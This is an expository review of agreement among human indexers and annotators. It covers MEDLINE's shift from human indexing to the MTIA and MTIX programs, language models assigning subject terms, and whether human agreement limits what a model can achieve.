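Indexers generally agree more about the central subject of a text than about its lesser ones. Moreno Fernández and colleagues found 61.1 per cent agreement on the principal headings in MEDLINE and 48.2 per cent on main headings in general. In PsycINFO, however, Leininger found 43.2 per cent agreement on major terms and 49.0 per cent on all terms. When she compared one indexer's major terms with everything on the other's list, agreement rose to 49.3 per cent. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about which terms to label "major" rather than which terms applied. The six-point gap between major terms and all terms may also be chance, since the sample was only 60 records.

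Agreement also varies with the kind of subject. Funk and Reid found that terms for anatomy, organisms, and chemicals and drugs were unusually common in MEDLINE articles with high agreement, while terms for techniques, psychology and health care were unusually common in those with low agreement. An organism or a drug usually has a name that appears in the text, whereas an indexer often has to infer that an article is about a subject such as the quality of care. The length and language of the article made no difference. In LILACS, by contrast, median agreement was 33 per cent for documents with an abstract and 18 per cent for those without, perhaps because an abstract gives both indexers the same summary.

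Agreement usually falls as indexers assign more terms. The two institutions in Reich and Biever's study gave the agronomy articles about nine terms each and the nutrition articles about six. The number of shared terms was nearly the same, at 2.2 and 2.6 per article, so the other institution did not use most of the extra agronomy terms. Moreno Fernández and colleagues found the same tendency in LILACS, but the correlation was weak (−0.27), and the number of terms accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in agreement.

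Agreement seems to follow a different pattern for pictures than for text. In Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty (2011), *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales*, several indexers assigned terms to the same images. Agreement ranged from 10.8 to 48.0 per cent and tended to be higher when indexers used more terms. It differed little between photographs and other images.

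The two patterns need not conflict. Suppose two indexers choose at random from six equally good terms for an image. If each picks two, Hooper's measure will be about 20 per cent. If each picks four, it will be about 50 per cent, because more of their choices must overlap. The Welsh indexers averaged only 3.8 terms per image, so they may still have been choosing among the obvious ones. Indexers who assign nine terms to an article have probably moved on to details that a colleague would skip. This is only a possible explanation, and the Welsh study was small.

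A larger and more specific vocabulary gives indexers more ways to differ. In Information Science Abstracts, agreement was highest for terms from the small controlled vocabulary and lowest for a type of term that indexers could also put in their own words. Adding subheadings in MEDLINE lowered agreement, since indexers who chose the right heading could still attach different subheadings. Iivonen (1990), in *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, compared indexers from different organisations and found that their agreement differed clearly depending on whether she matched terms, concepts or broader aspects of a subject. *Social tagging in the life sciences* reports a similar effect among users of two websites who tagged scientific papers in their own way, without common rules. Their tags matched the professional MeSH terms better as the researchers compared them at broader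 levels of meaning.

Part of this effect is automatic, since everyone will agree if the only category is "science". High agreement on broad topics may therefore mean only that the topics are too broad to distinguish texts.

The structure of a vocabulary, as well as its size, may affect how far indexers agree. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva built three versions of a library science vocabulary: a list of terms with their synonyms, a thesaurus that also showed broader and narrower terms, and the same thesaurus with a definition for every term. In their study, 54 students and 9 professional indexers each used one version to index three abstracts. They gave near matches half marks when measuring agreement.

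| Vocabulary | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| List of terms | 34.2% | 55.7% |
| Thesaurus | 26.5% | 31.3% |
| Thesaurus with definitions | 31.9% | 23.7% |

The professionals agreed much more than the students when they used the plain list, but less when they had definitions. The researchers suggest that the professionals may have chosen terms by their stated definitions instead of by their own existing ideas, or that the tool was unfamiliar. Only three professionals used each version, so one unusual person could have changed the result. Among the students, agreement rose steadily with years of study only when they had definitions, from 25.9 per cent in the second year to 35.8 per cent in the fifth.

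An earlier experiment by Hudon, which Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva describe, also found little benefit from definitions. Novice indexers with definitions agreed no better on their full lists of terms than those without. They agreed better on the main terms for seven of the twelve documents, which could easily happen by chance.

Working in the same place may increase agreement more than sharing a rulebook does. In LILACS, median agreement was 50 per cent when both indexers came from the same country and 17 per cent when they came from different ones, although all used the same vocabulary. Indexers from the same country may have had the same teachers, and some may have worked in the same office. They were also more likely to read and index in the same language.

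### Indexers who repeat their own work

Differences in training and local habit cannot explain why an indexer disagrees with their own earlier choices. To compare this disagreement with disagreement between indexers, Hurwitz had indexers repeat their own work and gave some chapters to a second indexer with a similar subject background and experience. This matching makes it less likely that differences in expertise explain any gap between the two results.

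According to Iivonen's 1993 article on calculating consistency, indexers agree with themselves more than with each other. Memory may account for part of this, because an indexer who recalls a chapter may also recall the headings they gave it, and so appear more consistent than they would be on a similar text they hadn't seen. Waiting several months before indexing the text again reduces this problem, but may not remove it for a book that someone indexed from beginning to end.

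### Is consistency a sign of quality?

William Cooper (1969), in *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, disputed the assumption, common among researchers who measure consistency, that it is a clue to how good the indexing is. He set out two hypotheses about how consistency and quality might be connected and gave a counterexample that refuted both. He concluded that researchers could learn little about quality from measuring consistency until someone had worked out equations connecting agreement with successful searching.

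Agreement between indexers does not determine whether a searcher finds an article, which depends on whether the indexer chose a term the searcher would use. If the indexers of a medical database gave every article the single term "medicine", they would agree perfectly, but a search for captopril would find nothing. If instead one indexer gave an article the terms "captopril" and "hypertension", and another gave it "captopril" and "snake venoms", they would agree on one term out of three, or 33 per cent, but a search for captopril would find the article whichever of them had indexed it.

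Indexers can also agree because they share a bad habit. Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, points out that people who rely too much on titles will tend to index consistently but poorly. Indexers who share a misunderstanding could likewise agree on the wrong term. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* cites a finding that 26.8 per cent of articles with the MeSH term *Overdiagnosis* did not discuss it. Overdiagnosis means finding a real condition that would never have caused harm, but many of these articles were about misdiagnosis or false positive tests. Human indexers did much better with randomised controlled trials, which are clearly defined. They missed about 3 per cent of these trials, and about 5 per cent of the articles they labelled as trials were something else.

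Defenders of consistency have replied in several ways. *Indexing consistency and quality* (Zunde and Dexter, 1969), published in the same journal issue as Cooper's article, proposed a measure that gives more credit for agreement on important terms, and compared it with a separate measure of quality. Indexers who agree only on trivia get less credit under this measure, but someone still has to decide which terms are important. Funk and Reid argued more modestly that consistency measures how reliable the indexing is. They accepted that no article has one correct set of terms, and therefore that nobody can measure quality directly.

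Svenonius and McGarry challenged the idea that there is no correct answer. According to Hjørland, they set out to test whether Library of Congress headings are clearly right or wrong at least 80 per cent of the time, and concluded from a study of 100 books that headings can be assigned objectively. If they are right, at least one of two cataloguers who disagree about a clear case is wrong, and low consistency is evidence of mistakes.

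Moreno Fernández and colleagues report that most writers still expect consistent indexing to produce better searches. Reich and Biever explain that searchers who cannot predict which of several similar terms an indexer chose have to search for all of them, and so get more irrelevant results. Their examples suggest that the harm depends on the kind of disagreement. Someone who searches for "planting date" will miss an article filed only under "sowing date". A search for captopril, however, is unaffected if a second indexer adds "snake venoms".

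## How consistently models assign topics

A model can give a text the same topic on every run and still disagree with other models or with people. Researchers measure these kinds of agreement separately, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Rerunning and rewording the prompt

Language models generate words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different labels on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) reports a test in which three models twice sorted German answers about why people take part in surveys, with the temperature set to zero. Mistral NeMo gave identical labels both times. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 came close, with an intraclass correlation above 0.93, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the three, but it still sorted the answers rather poorly without further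 training on examples.

A model's labels vary more between runs when the temperature is higher and a text can have several labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o repeatedly labelled texts for distorted habits of thought. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.78 for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.52 for GPT-4o at 0.7, measured by a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. But GPT-4 at the lower temperature gave over 90 per cent of the texts at least one label in common across all runs. It seems to have varied mostly in the additional labels it chose, much as indexers do with a document's minor subjects.

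Rewording a prompt can change a model's labels more than rerunning it does, and a researcher who only reruns a single prompt will not detect this. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) describes a task close to topic assignment, in which models sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a location. One prompt told the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the expected type of answer. Another asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. GPT-4o mini was right 80.8 per cent of the time with the first and 54.6 per cent with the second, so the rewording must have changed its label on at least 26 per cent of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 39.2 to 75.6 per cent across equivalent prompts. Both are small models from 2024, and larger current ones may be steadier.

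### Different models, same texts

Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, measured agreement within and between eight models from five companies, including Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4.1. The models labelled 13,166 short passages from interviews in one organisation, on subjects such as AI training and employee engagement. Each model labelled all the passages three times with categories it had drawn up from a sample of the interviews, and three times with a shared set of categories written by Claude Opus 4.8.

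Agreement between a model's own runs averaged 0.76 to 0.92 (Krippendorff's alpha), depending on the model. Agreement between different models using the shared categories was about 0.69. These figures use different sets of categories, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much changing the model matters.

These alphas are also stricter than they look. A passage could have several labels, and the researchers gave partial credit for overlapping lists by multiplying Hooper's measure by a penalty. Suppose one run labels a passage "training" and "workload" and another labels it only "training". Hooper's measure is one half, and the penalty is two-thirds when one list contains the other, so the similarity is one third.

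The models differed more in the categories they invented. Given the same interviews, some models created about 15 categories on average and others about 25. A model can apply its own categories very consistently even if they combine things that another model would separate.

### Why models that agree may share errors

Tamme and colleagues warn that agreement between repeated runs of one model cannot replace an independent check, because the runs share the same training. The same applies, less strongly, to different models. They learn from much of the same public text, and in a labelling study they all get the same category definition. They may all make the same mistake if that definition is misleading or if a word in the text doesn't have its usual meaning.

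Suppose two models each decide whether texts belong to a topic, and each is wrong on 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82 per cent of the texts and are both wrong on 1 per cent, so about one in 82 of the labels they agree on is wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every text, and one label in ten is wrong. Keeping only the labels they agree on removes most of the errors in the first case and none in the second, although agreement is higher in the second.

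Tamme and colleagues did not collect human labels, so we cannot tell from their 0.69 which of these cases is closer to the truth. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared models with people, using one yes-or-no category from each of 14 political science studies and 100 texts for each category. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts using the same written instructions. The researchers did not discuss hard cases, because the models could not have benefited from the discussion.

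Every model except an older, weaker one agreed with the students about as much as the students agreed with each other. The models agreed less with the students where the students agreed less with each other. The models also disagreed with each other mostly on texts that divided the students, which suggests that ambiguous texts or instructions caused much of the disagreement. Paid online workers who labelled the same texts agreed with the students much less than the models did.

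GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions and was also one of the models tested, which might have favoured the models. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern with the original, more detailed instructions from three papers, so GPT-5.5's role in writing the instructions probably does not explain the result. The human benchmark is more questionable, because three people who had trained together on the categories would probably have agreed more often. The people and the models may also have made the same errors, and the study does little to rule this out.

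### From suggestions to replacement at MEDLINE

The US National Library of Medicine has moved further from human indexing than most libraries. Its Medical Text Indexer (MTI) began suggesting terms to MEDLINE's human indexers in 2002. In 2014, according to Mork and colleagues, MTI's agreement with the indexers by Hooper's measure was 35.2 per cent on main headings and 62.0 per cent on check tags. Both figures were about 13 points below the agreement between two human indexers that Funk and Reid found in 1983. The comparison still favoured MTI, because indexers consulted its suggestions for 62 per cent of articles and may have adopted terms they would not otherwise have chosen.

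The library replaced first-line human indexing in stages because its indexers could not keep up with new articles. At its peak, the backlog exceeded 850,000 articles, and a new article typically waited one to three months to be indexed. MTIA, the rule-based version that took over fully in April 2022, indexed new articles within a day. Besides matching keywords, it applied hundreds of handwritten rules, such as not treating the word "patients" in veterinary journals as a sign of human subjects.

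MTIA often missed important concepts. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, judged 711 of its records from early 2023. Librarians listed the main concepts of each article before they saw the program's terms. They found the indexing adequate for 53 per cent of the records, while 43 per cent lacked a term for a significant concept. One article described a video for teaching families about chronic urticaria, a skin condition. Its record had no term for education but included *Copper*, probably because the abstract abbreviated the condition to CU. The study had no records indexed by people for comparison, so it cannot show how much worse MTIA was than the indexers it replaced.

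A single program can also repeat one mistake throughout a database, whereas many indexers are likely to make different ones. A later commentary, *Still a filtering failure?* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2026), cites a finding that about 100 MTIA records should have had the heading for intersex people but none did, so a search that relied on that heading would have missed them all.

### How accurate the present system is

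In April 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network. According to NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024), the network learned from millions of articles published between 2007 and 2022, and calculates which terms are likely to fit a new article. It uses the title, abstract, journal name and dates, whereas human indexers read the full text.

The library scores the program by treating the human indexer's terms as correct. On about 40,000 articles, MTIX had an F1 score (Rolling's measure) of 74 per cent and MTIA had 58 per cent, or about 59 and 41 per cent by Hooper's measure. Funk and Reid's human indexers agreed on 55.4 per cent of all headings. For check tags, MTIX's F1 of 87 per cent converts to 77 per cent by Hooper's measure, compared with 74.7 per cent for the human pairs. MTIX therefore seems to agree with an indexer about as well as a second indexer would. The comparison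 is approximate, because MTIX's overall score includes some kinds of term that Funk and Reid's does not, and the human figures are four decades old.

Treating one indexer's choices as correct makes a program look less accurate than it is. At a public briefing, the National Library of Medicine (2024) said its indexers had re-examined 185 articles where MTIX and the original indexer differed. They judged nearly two-thirds of the program's extra terms to be at least as good as the original ones, and only 12 per cent to be plain errors. Counting the good ones as correct raised precision from 72 to 88 per cent. Recall rose only from 67 to 69 per cent, because most of the terms MTIX had left out did belong. The indexers were assessing known differences between the program and a colleague, which may have affected their judgment, and the library has not published the details. In *Assessing the performance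 of the National Library of Medicine’s Medical Text Indexer*, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) announced an independent study of whether MTIX captures articles' main concepts, but they had no results to report in June.

Accuracy varies a good deal by term. F1 is 96 per cent for *Humans* and 92 per cent for *Animals*. The weakest check tags are those for newborn babies, adolescents, young adults and people over 80, probably because abstracts often omit exact ages. The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from February 28, 2024 NLM Office Hours* (2024) reports that, among subject headings, MTIX does better on organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy than on psychology, sociology, policy and methods. Human indexers showed a similar pattern in 1983. According to the library, MTIX learned from human indexers' work and so does worst on the terms they used inconsistently. On those terms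 it is more likely to omit a heading than to add a wrong one. For most single terms, results vary too much between test sets for the library to give a reliable figure.

MTIX also cannot learn a new heading without many examples, and the library no longer produces these by hand in large numbers. At the launch, the library planned to index new headings by word matching, as MTIA had done. People still check about a third of the records, focusing on genes, proteins and article types such as clinical trials. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 64 publications, concludes that MTIX is not yet fully equivalent to human indexing. That seems right for recall and for new headings, but MTIX has done better than people on at least one practical test.

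### Human studies filed as animal studies

Researchers who review the evidence on a medical treatment often want only studies of people. A common search filter, recommended by the Cochrane organisation, removes every record that has an animal heading but lacks the heading *Humans*. If an indexer or a program omits *Humans* from a human study that has an animal heading, the filter removes that study from the reviewers' search results.

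Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Filtering failure*, measured how often this happens. They ran Cochrane's search for randomised trials on articles from 2021 and 2022 and kept only the records the filter had removed. Two people independently checked whether each record was a human study, counting laboratory work on human cells. Their 2026 follow-up used the same method on records that MTIX had indexed.

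| Indexing | Period | Records removed | Human studies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human indexers | 2021–2022 | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) |
| MTIA with human revision | 2021–2022 | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) |
| MTIA alone | 2021–2022 | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) |
| MTIX alone | May–December 2024 | 2,285 | 25 (1.1%) |

The error rate under MTIX was half that under human indexing, and chance would produce a gap this large about once in 500 times. MTIX learned from human indexers, but a program that learns from many people need not copy each person's mistakes. The gap between MTIA and the human indexers was wider for clinical trials on people, which made up 1.38 per cent of the records removed under MTIA and 0.20 per cent of those removed under human indexing.

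The most common cause of error, for people and both programs, was a paper that reported several studies. A paper might combine a survey of patients with an experiment on mice, and the indexer or program would record only the mice. Half of the 56 human studies that the indexers mislabelled came from papers that also covered animal research. MTIA also had weaknesses of its own. In 32 of its 205 errors, the abstract only mentioned earlier work on animals. In another 39, the study involved an animal product such as meat or milk, so a review could miss a diet trial because its participants drank milk.

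The comparison is limited because the MTIX records come from a later period than the others, and the mix of research may have changed. Most records that the filter removes are animal studies, so if journals published twice as many of these, the error rate would fall by about half without any improvement in indexing. The MTIX figure also leaves out records that people had revised. Because the researchers examined only removed records, they could not tell what share of all human studies the filter loses or how many animal studies it lets through.

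### Language models as subject indexers

MTIX was built for one vocabulary, but general-purpose language models can suggest subject terms without being trained for a particular vocabulary. A 2025 contest, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), tested how well they do this using the catalogue of TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. Each system received a title and abstract in German or English and had to suggest terms from a German controlled vocabulary of about 200,000. Fourteen teams took part, according to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025).

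*DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (Kluge and Kähler, 2025) describes the German National Library's entry, which used ready-made language models without training them on the catalogue. Several models each read a few example records and wrote keywords for the new text. A smaller model matched each keyword to the nearest permitted term, and another language model rated the terms for relevance. Kluge and Kähler tried 135 combinations of model and prompt and kept 20. Combining the outputs of those 20 improved the results greatly, which suggests that the models made partly different errors.

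The organisers ranked the systems twice, first by comparing their terms with those in the catalogue and then by subject experts' judgments. The table gives recall averaged over lists of different lengths, which decided the first ranking, and F1 for each system's top five terms. The expert figures come from the stricter of two counts, which treated correct but irrelevant terms as errors.

| System | Catalogue: average recall | Catalogue: F1, top five | Experts: average recall | Experts: F1, top five |
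|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annif | 0.630 | 0.343 | 0.448 | 0.363 |
| DUTIR831 | 0.605 | 0.335 | 0.485 | 0.384 |
| RUC | 0.586 | 0.302 | 0.465 | 0.359 |
| German National Library | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.509 | 0.412 |

The German National Library's system ranked fourth when scored against the catalogue and first when judged by experts. It ranked lower against the catalogue partly because it suggested only about 18 terms per record, which limited its recall when the scoring allowed up to 50. By F1 on the top five terms, it ranked third against the catalogue.

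Kluge and Kähler attribute the rest of the gap to the formal rules that TIB's specialists follow, which a term can break even when it describes a book well. Systems trained on the catalogue can learn those rules, but a system that has seen only a few examples mostly cannot. The score against the catalogue therefore measures partly how well a system describes a book and partly how well it imitates TIB's cataloguing.

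Scoring against the catalogue also counts a good term as an error whenever the cataloguer left it out. The German National Library's precision on its top five terms was 25 per cent against the catalogue and 53 per cent when experts judged them. Dividing the number of correct suggestions by recall gives a rough estimate of how many terms per record counted as correct under each standard. The estimate is between two and three for the catalogue and nearly eight for the experts. Even if all five suggested terms were sensible, about half would therefore be marked wrong against the catalogue. The experts may have been somewhat lenient, since it is easier to accept a plausible term than to think of it, but they also judged the other teams' suggestions, so leniency alone would not explain the change in rank.

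In *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026) trained models to reproduce the printed index to two works by Voltaire. The models reached an F1 of up to 0.67. The researchers consider this a lower bound because many of the headings counted as wrong suited the page, but they did not measure how many.

Experts sometimes prefer the same system that best matches the catalogue. In *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset*, D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2026) compared three systems on TIB's records, including later versions of Annif and of the prompted approach. They scored each system's top five suggestions against the catalogue's terms, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Annif, which combines language models with methods trained on the catalogue, scored 0.60, and the prompted system scored 0.49. Annif also came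 first when librarians judged a small sample from five subject areas.

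## Whether human agreement limits what a model can achieve

Researchers have often treated human agreement as a ceiling on what a model can achieve, because people supply both the labels a model learns from and the labels used to score it. On this view, if two people give the same label only 82 per cent of the time, no model can do better than 82 per cent, and a model that reaches that figure has solved the task. Hill and colleagues built a new test of word similarity in 2015 partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on the older ones.

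Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim that human agreement limits what a model can achieve, with the help of a professional literature search service. They found six papers that asserted it, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source, and neither their own search nor the service's found a work that established it. The six papers also differ in what they assert. Resnik and Lin described a limit "on our ability to measure automated performance", while Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim described bounds "on the accuracy of any classifier". A limit on how well we can measure a model's accuracy does not limit the accuracy itself.

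The argument that human agreement limits what a model can achieve treats three possible limits as one. The first is on true accuracy, which is how often the model gives the label that the category definition requires, whether or not anyone knows that label. The second is on the measured score, which is how often the model matches the reference labels. The third is on how often the model agrees with a randomly chosen annotator.

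### Scoring against labels that are sometimes wrong

Suppose a category definition gives every text one right answer, yes or no. If two annotators are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 82 per cent of the texts. A perfect model agrees with each of them on 90 per cent, eight points more than they agree with each other. But if one annotator's labels serve as the reference, the model scores only 90 per cent, and all of its apparent errors are the annotator's mistakes.

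An imperfect model that is right on a share m of the texts, with mistakes independent of the annotator's, has an expected score of

S = 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.1 + 0.8m

A model as good as the annotators (m = 0.9) therefore scores 82 per cent. Human agreement is the score that another annotator of the same quality would get, so it marks human-level performance, and a better model can exceed it. Faulty labels also make improvements look smaller than they are. A model that makes half as many mistakes as the annotators scores only 86 per cent, four points more than they would.

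The 90 per cent limit on the measured score assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the annotator's. A model that has learned the annotator's habits can score higher by repeating the annotator's errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a system for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, estimates that 97.1 per cent of its reference labels are right and warns that a score much above that would mean agreeing with labelling errors. The estimate comes from 197 clips that one person listened to, and three of that person's judgments turned out to be wrong. The best model scored 86 per cent, so faulty labels were not yet limiting its score.

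Researchers can raise the limit on the measured score by collecting more labels for each text. In the example above, the majority vote is right 97 per cent of the time with three annotators and 99 per cent with five, so a perfect model would get those scores. Any two annotators would still agree 82 per cent of the time.

The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with human ratings also depends on how many ratings are averaged, even when the images and models stay the same. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe images looked, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. The expected maximum was 0.37 (the square root of 0.138) against a single rating and 0.74 against the average of an image's ratings, with 7.4 ratings per image.

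Better reference labels can also make a model look superhuman when it isn't. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the quality of scientific figures, a system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4 per cent of the time, while pairs of raters came within one point of each other 71.5 per cent of the time. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly. An average is steadier than one person's rating, so a person would also come closer to the average than to another rater. A fair test would compare each rater, and then the system, with the average of the other raters.

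### When no fact settles the label

A boundary case is a text that competent people label differently even when they apply the same definition. Suppose 60 per cent of competent annotators would put a page on captopril under toxicology, 40 per cent would not, and the definition does not settle the question. The page then has no correct label, so a model's true accuracy on it is undefined. The model's answer can match at most 60 per cent of the annotators.

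This limit is real, but it still isn't human agreement. Two annotators chosen at random agree about the page with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, while a model that always gives the more popular answer agrees with 60 per cent of them. The same holds for any split. The chance that two random annotators agree is the sum of the squared vote shares:

p₁² + p₂² + … ≤ p_max(p₁ + p₂ + …) = p_max

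Here p_max is the largest share. The two sides are equal only when annotators are unanimous or split evenly among the labels they use. On every other text, a model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses the same reasoning to define the lowest possible error against a random annotator. This error is 1 − p_max for one text, and the average of 1 − p_max over all texts for a dataset. Inoshita treats it separately from the error against a majority vote, which has a different limit.

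On the captopril page, a majority of five annotators would choose the more popular answer 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so about 98 per cent. If a large enough panel set the reference labels, a model could score almost perfectly on pages like this one while 40 per cent of competent people rejected each of its answers. A large panel makes the reference label stable, but does not make the label correct in the way that a vote on a clear case can be.

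### Systems that beat human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored above human agreement. Their tasks included finding heart-attack diagnoses in patient records and detecting lies in trial recordings, a task at which people did barely better than chance. The systems' median score was 0.84, and the median human agreement was 0.75.

Some of these comparisons are loose because most of the systems were scored with F1, while human agreement is often reported as kappa, which tends to be lower. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, such as when annotators mark phrases in a long document. Their argument doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a witness is lying. The search was also for counterexamples, so it cannot show how common they are.

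*HUME* (2025) reports a wider gap between people and models, measured in percentages. Two people who sorted 48 texts by emotion agreed on 52 per cent of them. They matched the reference labels 46 per cent of the time, and the best model matched them 87 per cent of the time. The model may have learned conventions behind the reference labels that the two people did not know. A model's measured score can therefore exceed the rate at which people agree, though this does not show that the model understands emotion better than they do.

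Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to find out when a model's performance can exceed the agreement between annotators. Each simulated text was a single number, and the larger the number, the more likely an annotator was to label it "yes". The probability was 50 per cent at 0, for example, and 73 per cent at 1. Two simulated annotators followed this rule but made their random choices separately. Each labelled half of 1,000 training texts, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. Both annotators then labelled 100 new texts.

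Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 was 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16. The model scored higher because it learned which answer was more likely and gave it every time. If a text has a 73 per cent chance of a yes, the two annotators agree on it about 61 per cent of the time, but a model that always answers yes agrees with each of them 73 per cent of the time. The simulation thus applies the arithmetic of the captopril page to many texts. It does not test accuracy, because the simulated texts have no correct labels apart from the annotators' probabilities.

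Richie and colleagues then tried 54 combinations of less convenient conditions. In some, one annotator was more willing to say yes than the other. This widened the model's lead, because the model learned a threshold between theirs, which put it closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In others, the annotators followed their rule more strictly, which raised human agreement to levels that researchers usually accept. The model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other when kappa between them was 0.61, their thresholds differed slightly and the model lacked a little of the information they used.

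The model did worse than the annotators in eight of the 54 combinations. In all eight, the annotators used information that the model did not have, and in seven the researchers had also made the model's answers partly random. In the eighth, the missing information was fairly important, and the annotators shared a threshold and applied it very consistently. A model that lacks information can still do better than people, though. MTIX does not use full articles, but it mislabelled fewer human studies as animal research than the indexers did.

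In 1970, long before language models, Lewis Goldberg reported that a model trained to imitate experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts.

Human agreement helps predict how well a model will do, which may be why people still believe it sets a ceiling. Boguslav and Cohen found that systems tended to score higher on tasks where people agreed more, both among the systems that beat human agreement (a rank correlation of 0.81) and among those that didn't (0.65). Richie and colleagues add that earlier models usually scored below human agreement because they lacked so much of what annotators knew, which made it look as if human agreement limited them.

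Current models beat human agreement on some tasks and fall short on others. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The method draws several human labels for each item, typically three, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. A model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than about 10 per cent. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. In many of these cases the swap raised agreement, which shows that a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other.

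An earlier method, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each human annotator and accepts it if it does at least about as well as half or more of them. Both methods accept a model that agrees with people better than they agree with each other. Omar and colleagues point out that such a model would be rejected by a rival method that requires it to be statistically equivalent to a person. None of these methods can show that the labels people agree on are correct.

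### What agreement implies about the annotators

Human agreement does limit somebody's true accuracy, but it is the annotators'. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved this for tasks in which every item has one correct label, even if nobody knows it. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, so their agreement is at least as high as the probability that both are right. The theorem assumes that annotators are positively correlated, meaning that if one of them is right about a text, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

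average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

If annotators agree on 82 per cent of texts, the limit is 90.6 per cent, just above the 90 per cent in the worked example. Strictly, the average must include each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit to 95 per cent for two annotators. The increase is smaller with more annotators.

A companion theorem shows that the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the reference labels, provided that where a reference label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one. If this minimum is higher than the maximum for the annotators, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

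Xu and colleagues applied this to published results. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, annotators could average at most 90 per cent accuracy by the strict formula, and the best model scored 92 per cent. The best model also exceeded the annotators' limit in judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, but with only 62 per cent confidence, because the test had fewer items and the margin was smaller.

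When there were five grades of sentiment, no model was demonstrably better than a person. The best model scored 59 per cent, below the 66 per cent limit that the looser formula put on the annotators' accuracy. That limit implies that pairs of annotators agreed about 44 per cent of the time, so the model still scored about 15 points above human agreement.

The method can fail badly if annotators share a bias and the model learns it. Suppose three annotators label 1,000 texts under a definition of toxicology that covers only instructions for obtaining or using a toxin. Two of them wrongly include all 200 texts that merely mention venom, but label the rest correctly. The third labels every text correctly. Their true accuracies are 80, 80 and 100 per cent, an average of 87. Their average agreement is also 87 per cent, so the strict limit on their accuracy is 95 per cent.

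A model trained on the majority vote reproduces the mistake and matches the reference labels on every text. Its score of 100 per cent is above the limit for the annotators, so by this method it counts as better than the average annotator, even though its true accuracy of 80 per cent is worse.

The limit on the annotators still holds in this example, though their shared mistakes make it less informative by raising agreement. The assumption about the model fails, because the model is always wrong where the reference label is wrong. Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on invented tasks, such as finding the most common colour in a picture, and both held. But the models in those tests learned from computer-generated pictures and probably had little chance to pick up people's mistakes, whereas a topic classifier trained on human labels can easily learn them. Xu and colleagues recommend checking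 the assumptions against a small set of labels known to be correct, which would reveal the mistake about venom.

### Estimating the limit from a few votes

The limit for a boundary case depends on how all competent annotators would vote, but most datasets have only a few votes per text. If 30 per cent of annotators would disagree with the usual label, a panel of three will still be unanimous 37 per cent of the time. Counting votes therefore makes disagreement look rarer than it is, and the methods for correcting this rest on different assumptions.

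Inoshita shows how much this matters with GoEmotions, a collection of short texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, one widely used classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 39 per cent of the time. Different methods put the lowest possible rate between 15 and 40 per cent, so anywhere from none to most of the classifier's errors could have been avoidable. The highest estimate exceeded the classifier's actual rate, which Inoshita rightly treats as a sign of a bad estimate. The only conclusion that every method supported was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

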